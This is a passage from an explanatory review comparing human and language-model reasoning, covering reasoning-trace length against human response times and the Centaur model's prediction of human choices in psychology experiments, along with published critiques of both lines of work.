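Success on an altered problem rules out some shortcuts but does not show that the solver works like a person. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the scrambled-alphabet problems by writing code to look up the letters, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't solve the problems that way.

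To see which puzzles a model groups together, Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity on different puzzles. At the layer where the effect was strongest, 73 percent of comparisons showed more similar activity for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two that required different operations. Chance would give 50 percent. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, the figure was 65 percent. The model therefore represents something more general than the details of each grid, though its groupings follow the operations more closely than the concepts people designed the puzzles around. They have not yet tested, by intervening inside the network, whether the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles.

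## Does taking longer on the same problems show similar reasoning?

The time a solver spends on a problem can give a clue to its method that the answer alone does not. Psychologists treat response time as a sign of mental effort because harder problems usually take more steps. In *Study of EEG characteristics while solving scientific problems with different mental effort*, students spent about 9 seconds on simple science problems and 35 seconds on complex ones. They also rated the complex ones as requiring more effort and got fewer of them right. But response time includes reading the question and entering the answer, and people can answer faster by accepting more mistakes.

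How many seconds a model takes to answer depends largely on the hardware that runs it, so researchers count the tokens in its reasoning trace instead, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that their model writes more tokens on complex problems than on simple ones, though it sometimes writes too much on easy questions.

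### Seven tasks

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, tested whether reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. They compared people with DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks, then repeated the analysis with five other models. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, later reused the data. The table combines their descriptions of the human samples.

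| Task | Items | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic written in digits | 84 | 60 people, shared with the next task |
| Arithmetic written in words | 84 | the same 60 people |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning, such as working out an order from pairs | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgments about short stories | 144 | 58 people |
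| ARC grid puzzles | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within tasks, the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's trace on an item and people's average time on that item averaged 0.57 over the seven tasks. Across tasks, the correlation between the model's average trace length and people's average time was 0.97. For both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort and the grid puzzles took the most.

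The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points. A correlation that high is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tasks differ in many ways besides how much thought they need. A sum is short to read and its answer is a single number, while a grid puzzle contains several grids and people have to draw the answer cell by cell. Almost any measure that is low for sums and high for grid puzzles would correlate with human time across these tasks. When Hu and Wang left out the grid puzzles and used two other models, the correlation across the remaining six tasks was about 0.89.

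The within-task correlation of 0.57 is more informative because it compares problems of the same kind. How good it is depends on the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the reliability of the human times allows. Neither Hu and Wang nor Han-yu Wang reports that reliability, but it can be roughly estimated from the abductive reasoning study, where times based on about 30 people per item had a reliability of 0.86. Arithmetic, intuitive judgments and grid puzzles had only about ten responses per item. If people's times were equally consistent on those tasks, the Spearman-Brown formula would give a reliability of 0.67 and a ceiling of 0.82, so 0.57 would be about 70 percent of the maximum.

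Noise in the human times cannot explain every low correlation, though. The correlation was only 0.27 on relational reasoning, where the human data include more than 200 responses per item. Averages of that many responses should be very reliable, so much of the shortfall on this task must come from the model, either because different items are demanding for it than for people or because the length of a single trace is noisy.

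### Choosing the better explanation

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (September 2026) repeated the comparison on a new task and dealt with several of these problems. Each of the 160 items gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. The study had 120 participants, who each saw 40 items.

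The paper argues that abductive items are a stricter test than syllogisms. The wording of a syllogism reveals its logical form, and some forms are known to be hard, so a model could have learned to write more when it sees one of those forms. The form of the story about Alec doesn't indicate how hard the choice is. Abductive items may still contain other cues, such as an unusual event, that lead a model to write more.

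Longer items took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and time, so the study removed the effect of length from both the times and the traces. The remaining correlations between trace length and human time were:

| Model | Correlation with human time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
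| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-V3 does not produce a reasoning trace by default, so the prompt told it to write out steps. Its correlation with human times was the lowest, but not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's. The significance test treated the two correlations as if they came from separate groups of people, although both used the same human times, and this can make a real difference harder to detect. So it is unclear whether reasoning models match people's times better than a capable ordinary model does.

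Given a reliability of 0.86 for the human times, the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces explains 35 percent of the variance that any model could explain. That figure may be slightly too low, because the study removed the effect of item length before it compared people with models. If the 0.86 describes the original times, part of that reliability comes from item length. The adjusted times would then have a reliability of about 0.75, and trace length would explain about 40 percent. Either way, trace length does not explain most of the difference in how long people take on different stories.

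Part of the shortfall comes from using one trace per item. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token and can get stuck repeating itself. When the study averaged GPT-OSS-20B's trace lengths over 25 runs at the recommended temperature, their correlation with human time rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The correlation for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.23 to 0.32, while DeepSeek-R1's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Both the higher temperature and the averaging could have contributed, but averaging alone should help because it reduces random variation, as testing more people does. The original figure of 0.57 may therefore understate the match.

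The match also extends to judgments with no agreed right answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a platform's rules. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 judged the same pairs. When the wording of both posts was equally offensive, people took about 4.5 seconds longer (the typical time was 11 seconds), and all three models wrote much longer reasoning traces. Davidson assigned the wording at random, so the similarity in offensiveness must have caused the extra effort in both people and models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across problems that differ in unknown ways, though it covers only one source of difficulty.

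### What critics dispute

In three letters published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where the original study appeared, other researchers questioned what the correlations mean. De Varda and colleagues replied to each.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if models reason through their traces, changing the traces' length should change accuracy. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, and also tested the model with no trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They also compared 12 sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same amount for both. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions,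 and now reproduce that pattern without needing the extra text.

Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence when the problems are easy for the model. Reasoning models solve nearly all of the arithmetic items, so a longer trace has few errors to correct. In the abductive study, more effort did increase accuracy on the hardest third of the items. But if a model can solve a problem without writing a trace, the trace it normally writes cannot be a record of steps it needed. The trace's length might still reflect how hard the problem is.

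According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that traces do get longer as sums get harder, starting out very short on trivial ones. Hu and Wang checked this on two models with four ways of making a sum harder: using subtraction instead of addition, carrying a digit, adding a third number, and using two digits instead of one. They made 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings, and the harder version produced more tokens in 47 of the 48. The settings hardly changed the traces on arithmetic, so these amount to little more than 16 separate tests, but harder sums clearly tended to produce longer traces. Adding a third number had a strong effect, while some of the other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. A small increase in length for harder sums would fit both this result and Vankov and colleagues' report that one-digit and two-digit sums took a similar number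 of tokens.

Vankov and colleagues also reject a broader conclusion from the original study that humanlike reasoning can arise without built-in rules for manipulating symbols. A match in effort between models and people would not settle whether reasoning needs symbolic processes, because researchers disagree about whether reasoning models have learned such processes.

In a second letter, Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may help a model reach an answer even if the text does not describe the computation that produced the answer, because each token the model writes influences the next ones. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces don't have to be faithful for their length to track human effort, just as people's spoken accounts of their thinking need not be accurate.

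The two sides hold similar views here. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably does not take place in language. A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) goes further, saying that much of the text can be removed because it isn't useful. If so, the number of tokens is a rough sign of difficulty rather than a count of reasoning steps, and a correlation with human time is weak evidence that the steps are alike.

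Marin Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car to argue that behaviour can match even when the mechanisms differ. De Varda and colleagues accept that their result does not establish a shared algorithm, but they argue that the regularity still needs explaining. They suggest that systems that learn to solve problems correctly may spend more effort on the same problems because those problems demand it. If so, the correlations reflect the demands of the problems at least as much as how people and models solve them.

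### Changing the effort and the training

Yueqing Hu also tested the result in two studies with colleagues. In one, with Tianhong Wang, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B solved six of the seven tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlations between trace length and human time were all positive, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and task. The average correlation was almost identical at the three effort settings. Hu and Wang conclude that the match is fixed during training and doesn't depend on how much effort a user requests.

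The experiment cannot support much of that conclusion, because the effort setting had little effect on the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average trace was nearly the same length at low and high effort, and on the other tasks the changes were modest. When trace length barely changes, its correlation with human time will barely change either. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as an upper limit on length that the models seldom reach.

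Their statistical test was also inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses, here that the setting affects the match and that it doesn't. The values of 0.41 to 0.43 mean the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect, which is below the factor of 3 usually required for moderate evidence.

A setting that greatly lengthened the traces could still leave the correlations unchanged. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of time, so doubling the length of every trace would add the same amount to each trace's log length and leave the correlation the same. The setting could change the correlations only by lengthening some traces proportionally more than others.

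The way a model is trained seems to matter more. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement, in which they try many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers often then train a smaller model to imitate the resulting model's output, which is called distillation. According to Hu and Wang, an earlier study by Hu, Peng and colleagues found that the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for the original models but 0.34 for the distilled ones, even though the distilled models still wrote long traces.

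This counts against the simplest form of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If models matched human times only because they had copied long solutions to hard problems, the models trained only by copying should have matched at least as well. But a smaller model may also copy less accurately or less consistently, which would add noise to its trace lengths and lower the correlation. Training models of the same size by both methods, and averaging many runs of each, would separate the effect of copying from these other causes.

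### Successes and failures on the same puzzle

All of these studies measure which problems take more effort, but not what people and models do with the extra effort on hard problems. The next table uses invented figures to show how solvers can spend more effort on the same problems but use it differently. The figures assume that half of all attempts at each puzzle succeed.

| Puzzle | People who solve it | People who fail | People's average | Model when it solves it | Model when it fails | Model's average |
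|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 s | 40 s | 50 s | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| Medium | 120 s | 80 s | 100 s | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Hard | 240 s | 160 s | 200 s | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |

People's average time and the model's average output length both double from one puzzle to the next, so they correlate perfectly. But on every puzzle, people who fail spend less time than those who succeed, because most of them stop early. The model writes more when it fails, because it keeps going without finding the answer.

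To see this, researchers have to compare successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Comparing all successes with all failures would not reveal it, because attempts at hard puzzles take longer and fail more often. Suppose nine of ten people solve the easy puzzle and one of ten solves the hard one. Across both puzzles, successful attempts then average 78 seconds and failed ones 148, even though success takes longer than failure on each puzzle.

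Wang did this with the original study's data, using regressions with a separate typical time for each item. The models were DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen models, GLM-4.5-Air and the two GPT-OSS models. On the grid puzzles, people's average times correlated weakly with the models' trace lengths across items (0.16 to 0.30). The table shows the within-item results from Wang's separate analyses of people and models.

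| Task | People's successful attempts, compared with failed ones | Models' successful traces, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The grid puzzles show the same pattern as the invented figures. The results for intuitive judgments are in the same direction, though the human difference alone is uncertain. Relational reasoning is an exception, because both people and models took longer when they succeeded. When Wang analysed people and models together on the 58 items they shared, the models' result reversed, and their successful traces were about 39 percent shorter than their unsuccessful ones.

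That reversal comes from the method. In the joint analysis, the typical time for each item depends mostly on the human data, because there are thousands of human attempts but only six model answers per item. A model's trace can then look long because people were quick on that item. Each model also made only five to eight errors on the task, too few to settle which analysis is right. The revised paper therefore claims opposite patterns for people and models only on the other two tasks.

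### What the difference on grid puzzles may mean

The data contain no participant identities, so the comparison is between different people who tried the same puzzle, and it cannot show that the same person succeeds slowly and fails quickly. Some participants may have worked carefully throughout while others rushed, which would make successes slower than failures even if nobody decided to give up on a particular puzzle. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so the result for models also compares those that solved a puzzle with those that did not.

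The two measures also cover different activities, because people's time on a grid puzzle includes drawing the answer, while the token count stops before the model writes its final grid. Correct answers take longer to enter because they must be drawn in full, whereas someone who gives up can submit after a few clicks. When Wang accounted for the number of drawing actions, the extra time on successful attempts fell by about half on the logarithmic scale, from 27 to 13 percent. Some people who failed had worked hard, though. The slowest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 79 edits to the grid, compared with 16 for the fastest quarter.

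The models solved few of the puzzles. One Qwen model solved 20 of 400, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of 298. The best current models solve nearly all such puzzles, so the pattern may not hold for them.

Among grid-puzzle traces of similar length, failed ones contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones. On relational reasoning, failed traces contained more repetition. A model may stop when it finds a rule that fits all the examples and otherwise keep searching, which would make failed traces long.

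Wang explains the difference by what each solver stands to gain from continuing. In this account, a solver should take another step only if its value is positive:

value of another step = expected improvement in the result − cost of the step

Suppose another minute would raise someone's chance of solving a puzzle from 20 to 22 percent, and a solution is worth 50 cents to them. The extra minute is worth one cent, so most people would stop. A model has no such reason to stop unless its training penalised length, and training may even have rewarded features of long traces. People and models could therefore find the same puzzle equally hard and search for its rule in the same way but stop at different times, so a difference in persistence does not by itself show that they reason differently.

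Wang proposes testing whether the models' extra writing is useful by running the same model on the same puzzle many times, with randomly assigned limits on the length of its trace. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, the long failures result from a habit that solves more puzzles overall. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text adds little. A similar experiment with people could vary the payment for a correct answer. If higher pay made the quick failures longer and turned some of them into successes, those participants had been giving up on puzzles they could solve.

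## Does a model that predicts human choices reason like people?

The models in the earlier comparisons had mostly learned to give good answers, and researchers checked how closely those answers resembled people's. A model can also learn to predict what people will choose, including their mistakes. The best-known example is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025).

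Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments cover memory, learning, gambling and other kinds of decision. The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each response and any feedback.

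During training, the model read these transcripts and assigned a probability to each possible response wherever a participant had responded. The training adjusted the model to make the participant's actual response more probable. It ignored errors in predicting the rest of the text, so the model learned to predict choices rather than instructions. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

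### Scoring a prediction

Counting correct guesses would treat a prediction made with 51 percent confidence the same as one made with 99 percent. Binz and colleagues instead used the probability that a model gave to the choice the person really made:

score for one choice = −ln(probability of the actual choice)

They averaged this over all choices. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. In the next table, a person makes two choices, each between two options.

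| Predictor | Probability given to the first actual choice | Probability given to the second actual choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.37 |
| B | 95% | 10% | 1.18 |
| Even guess | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

Predictor B does worse than guessing because it gave a high probability to the wrong option on the second choice. An average score can also be turned back into a typical probability. For example, a score of 0.37 corresponds to 69 percent, the geometric mean of 80 and 60 percent.

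### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10 percent. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. They compared it with the original Llama and with established psychological models that were each built for a single kind of task. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks have different numbers of options.

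| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New kind of task: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

When tested on new participants, Centaur gave their actual choices a typical probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the single-task models and 56 percent for the original Llama. It beat the single-task models in all but one experiment.

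**Altered tasks.** In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to a particular place, where a second choice may bring a reward. The Psych-101 version uses spaceships that fly to planets, while the test version uses magic carpets. The other altered task, Maggie's farm, offers three options with uncertain rewards. Psych-101 contains similar tasks with two options or more than three, but none with exactly three.

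Centaur was tested on logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a kind of task that its training data, Psych-101, does not include. It predicted people's responses better than Llama did, but its predictions may still have been poor. LSAT questions have five options, and giving each an equal probability would score 1.61. If every response was a choice among five options, Centaur did slightly worse than guessing. If participants also gave responses with more possible values, the score for guessing would be higher. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six other tasks outside the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games, and report that it predicted people well in all of them.

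Success with new participants is the weakest of these results, because Centaur had been trained on many other people's choices in the same experiment. Suppose 80 percent of the people in the training data chose the safer gamble on one problem. A table containing only this figure would score about 0.50 on new participants, well ahead of guessing, which scores 0.69 (lower is better). The table wouldn't explain why people prefer the safer gamble, and it would be useless for a problem that wasn't in it. Success on a new kind of task rules out a table like this, though a model could still rely on habits that people show in many experiments, such as repeating their previous choice.

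### Was the comparison fair?

The single-task models were at a disadvantage against Centaur because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants, while Centaur could read a participant's earlier choices and adapt to that person. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

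On the altered tasks, the single-task models also kept the parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. On Maggie's farm, the single-task model scored 0.98, not far from the 1.10 that equal probabilities for three options would give, so Centaur's large lead there is partly due to a weak comparison model. The reused parameters did less harm on the two-step task. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that fitting the single-task model to data from the study that supplied the magic carpets improves its score from 0.61 to 0.59, which is still clearly worse than Centaur's 0.51.

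For most of the experiments, nobody knows how close Centaur came to the best possible score. Computing a noise ceiling from human data requires several responses to the same problem under the same conditions, but in most of these experiments each choice depends on the participant's own earlier choices and rewards. Ceilings are available for only two experiments. Centaur exceeded both, which was possible because it used each participant's earlier answers and the ceilings did not take those into account. When it had to predict each answer separately, it reached only about half of the ceiling, roughly level with the single-task models.

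### Taking information away

If Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task, they should get much worse when the description of the task is missing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, checked this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what the participant saw and did.
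- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.

Centaur still beat the single-task models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed the instructions or gave it false ones. When they left only the choices, it beat those models on two tasks. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. But its predictions were significantly better on every task with the full transcript, so it made some use of the information they removed.

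The false instruction is a questionable test, because Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, not to follow instructions. The altered transcript still showed a participant pressing keys other than J, and a person guessing the next key would soon stop expecting J too. Removing the instructions also left much of the task information in place, such as the description of each tree and the points for planting it in a tree-planting task. A stronger test would have Centaur predict the first few choices of real participants who had received unusual instructions, before their behaviour revealed the instructions.

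Centaur's developers had not answered questions about the critique when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme was "not refuted" because Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks. But he said they had shifted the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a wider test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained their own, smaller models on Psych-101, removed information step by step in 27 experiments, and measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained. For example, if the prediction error is 0.69 at chance, 0.44 with the full transcript and 0.48 with the shortened one, the model keeps 0.21 / 0.25, or 84 percent, of its advantage.

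| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The layout and past choices, with vague words in place of what the person saw and the results | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

(In the last two rows, the models also got a minimal list of the possible responses.)

Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding's result. But past choices alone were not enough on average, so most of these models' success depended on what participants had seen and what had happened to them. The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. A model that only lacked information could have given equal probabilities and scored at chance. These models gave too much probability to wrong choices, probably in part because the stripped text looked so unlike their training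 data. Training a model from the start on past choices alone would give a better measure of how much those choices can predict.

### Letting the model make the choices

In all of these tests, the model predicted one choice at a time and was then given the person's actual choice. Generating a whole session is harder because each choice the model makes affects what comes next. Suppose a participant chooses A for 55 rounds, notices that B has become the better option, and chooses B for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the rule has to play the game by itself, it keeps choosing A even after B becomes the better option.

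Namazova and colleagues compared models' ability to predict choices with their ability to make them on three tasks. In the first, one option paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama did, though the choices came from a simulated learner rather than from people. People usually switch within several rounds of the swap. When Centaur played the task itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. Llama adapted more normally.

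The second task tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a single-task model did, but it did not show this effect when making its own choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in simulations of the same task, Centaur scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and sought information to a similar degree. Centaur could score as well as people while choosing differently, but the claim about seeking information is hard to reconcile with Namazova and colleagues' result.

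The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number and must work out from feedback which rule applies and when it has changed. A single-task model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and played more like people. Centaur more often stuck to a rule after feedback showed it was wrong, and more often abandoned a rule that was working. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found in their own tests that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

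Researchers can still use simulated participants to develop ideas if they finally test those ideas on real people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants for each new experiment, then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with people. Testing on people guards against theories that are true only of Centaur.

### Does prediction explain anything?

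Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur provides none. A theory also rules out some results. No serious theory of memory allows for people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, but a network like Centaur would learn to predict that pattern if researchers trained it on invented data that showed it. If Centaur's predictions failed, the fault could lie in the training data, the training method, the design of the network or any of its parameters, so the failure would not refute any particular idea about how people think.

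Binz and colleagues partly answer the charge that Centaur could fit anything. In a game where participants predict another player's moves, Centaur was right 64 percent of the time when the player was human and 35 percent when it was an artificial agent. People in the original study also predicted human players better than artificial ones. This shows that the trained Centaur is tuned to human behaviour, but the objection still stands because it concerns what the same method could have learned from other data. The two sides are also closer than the title *Not Even Wrong* suggests, because Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step.

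Orr and colleagues also note that nobody has given people the tasks in the form that Centaur gets. In one experiment, people see colours on a screen and have to press a key quickly for one colour and hold back for the other. Centaur reads a sentence naming the colour. It may predict the key presses well, but it never has to stop itself from pressing a key, which is the ability the experiment was designed to study.

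Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from humanlike performance that a system works as people do. They list ways in which Centaur differs from standard accounts of the two-step task. For example, people can keep only about three or four things in mind at once, while Centaur can refer back to the whole session. They also object that Centaur's parameters stay fixed during the task, whereas people are thought to update their estimates after each reward. This objection is weaker, because a network with fixed parameters can still compute new estimates from a transcript that grows with every round.

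Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that good predictions do not require a special model by having five general-purpose language models predict 300 human decisions from information about the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the information included the reward on the current trial. When the researchers withheld it from two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from repeated answers, while Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model. The experiment therefore does little to show that ordinary models can match Centaur, though the argument about mechanisms doesn't depend on it.

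Brain recordings do not settle whether Centaur reasons like people either. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than the original Llama's did, but for people reading simple sentences, the correlation rose by only 0.007. According to both critiques, a brain and a model can each carry information about the same task without processing it in the same way. Researchers could learn how Centaur arrives at its predictions by intervening on parts of the network, as was done with gemma's attention heads, but they would still have to compare the result with a theory of how people make those choices.

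### A predictor as a yardstick for theories

Oh and Gobet accept that models like Centaur are not theories of cognition and propose a more modest use. A trained predictor can estimate how much structure there is in people's choices, which shows how much a simpler theory has left to explain. Suppose people choose between two options, and researchers have these three scores:

| | Score | Improvement on chance |
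|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 | 0 |
| Simple theory | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Trained predictor | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The theory achieves 0.10 / 0.25, or 40 percent, of the predictor's improvement. Without the predictor, researchers could not tell whether the theory's remaining errors were noise or a sign that it was missing something. They can now look for choices that the predictor got right and the theory got wrong.

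Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way in a study where people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1 produced a rule that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. On a measure that combines errors with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. In the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and a person can understand it. The researchers found and measured this improvement on the same participants, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

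The predictor's score shows that at least that much of people's behaviour is predictable, but a theory or a better predictor might score higher. If a new predictor scored 0.39 in the example, the theory's share would fall from 40 to 33 percent although the theory had not changed. A weak predictor can make a theory look complete when it isn't. On the card-sorting test, the single-task model already beat Centaur, so a researcher who used Centaur as the yardstick would have concluded that there was nothing left to explain. The gap can also come from something that has little to do with reasoning, such as a participant's habit of pressing the same key. A predictor can pick up that habit from earlier choices, while a theory of reasoning may reasonably leave it out.

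How far predictive accuracy can be trusted as a measure of human-like reasoning depends on whether the task resembles the training data. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Size made little difference when the models predicted new participants' choices in familiar experiments. The eight most comparable models scored between 0.51 and 0.54, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur if they trained enough added parameters. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and the largest in each family did best.

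The extra training also helped less on unfamiliar experiments. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Oh and Gobet therefore trust the estimates for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 but consider them unproven elsewhere. Adding participants from the same experiments brought ever smaller gains, so they suspect a wider range of experiments would help more, though they have not yet tested this.
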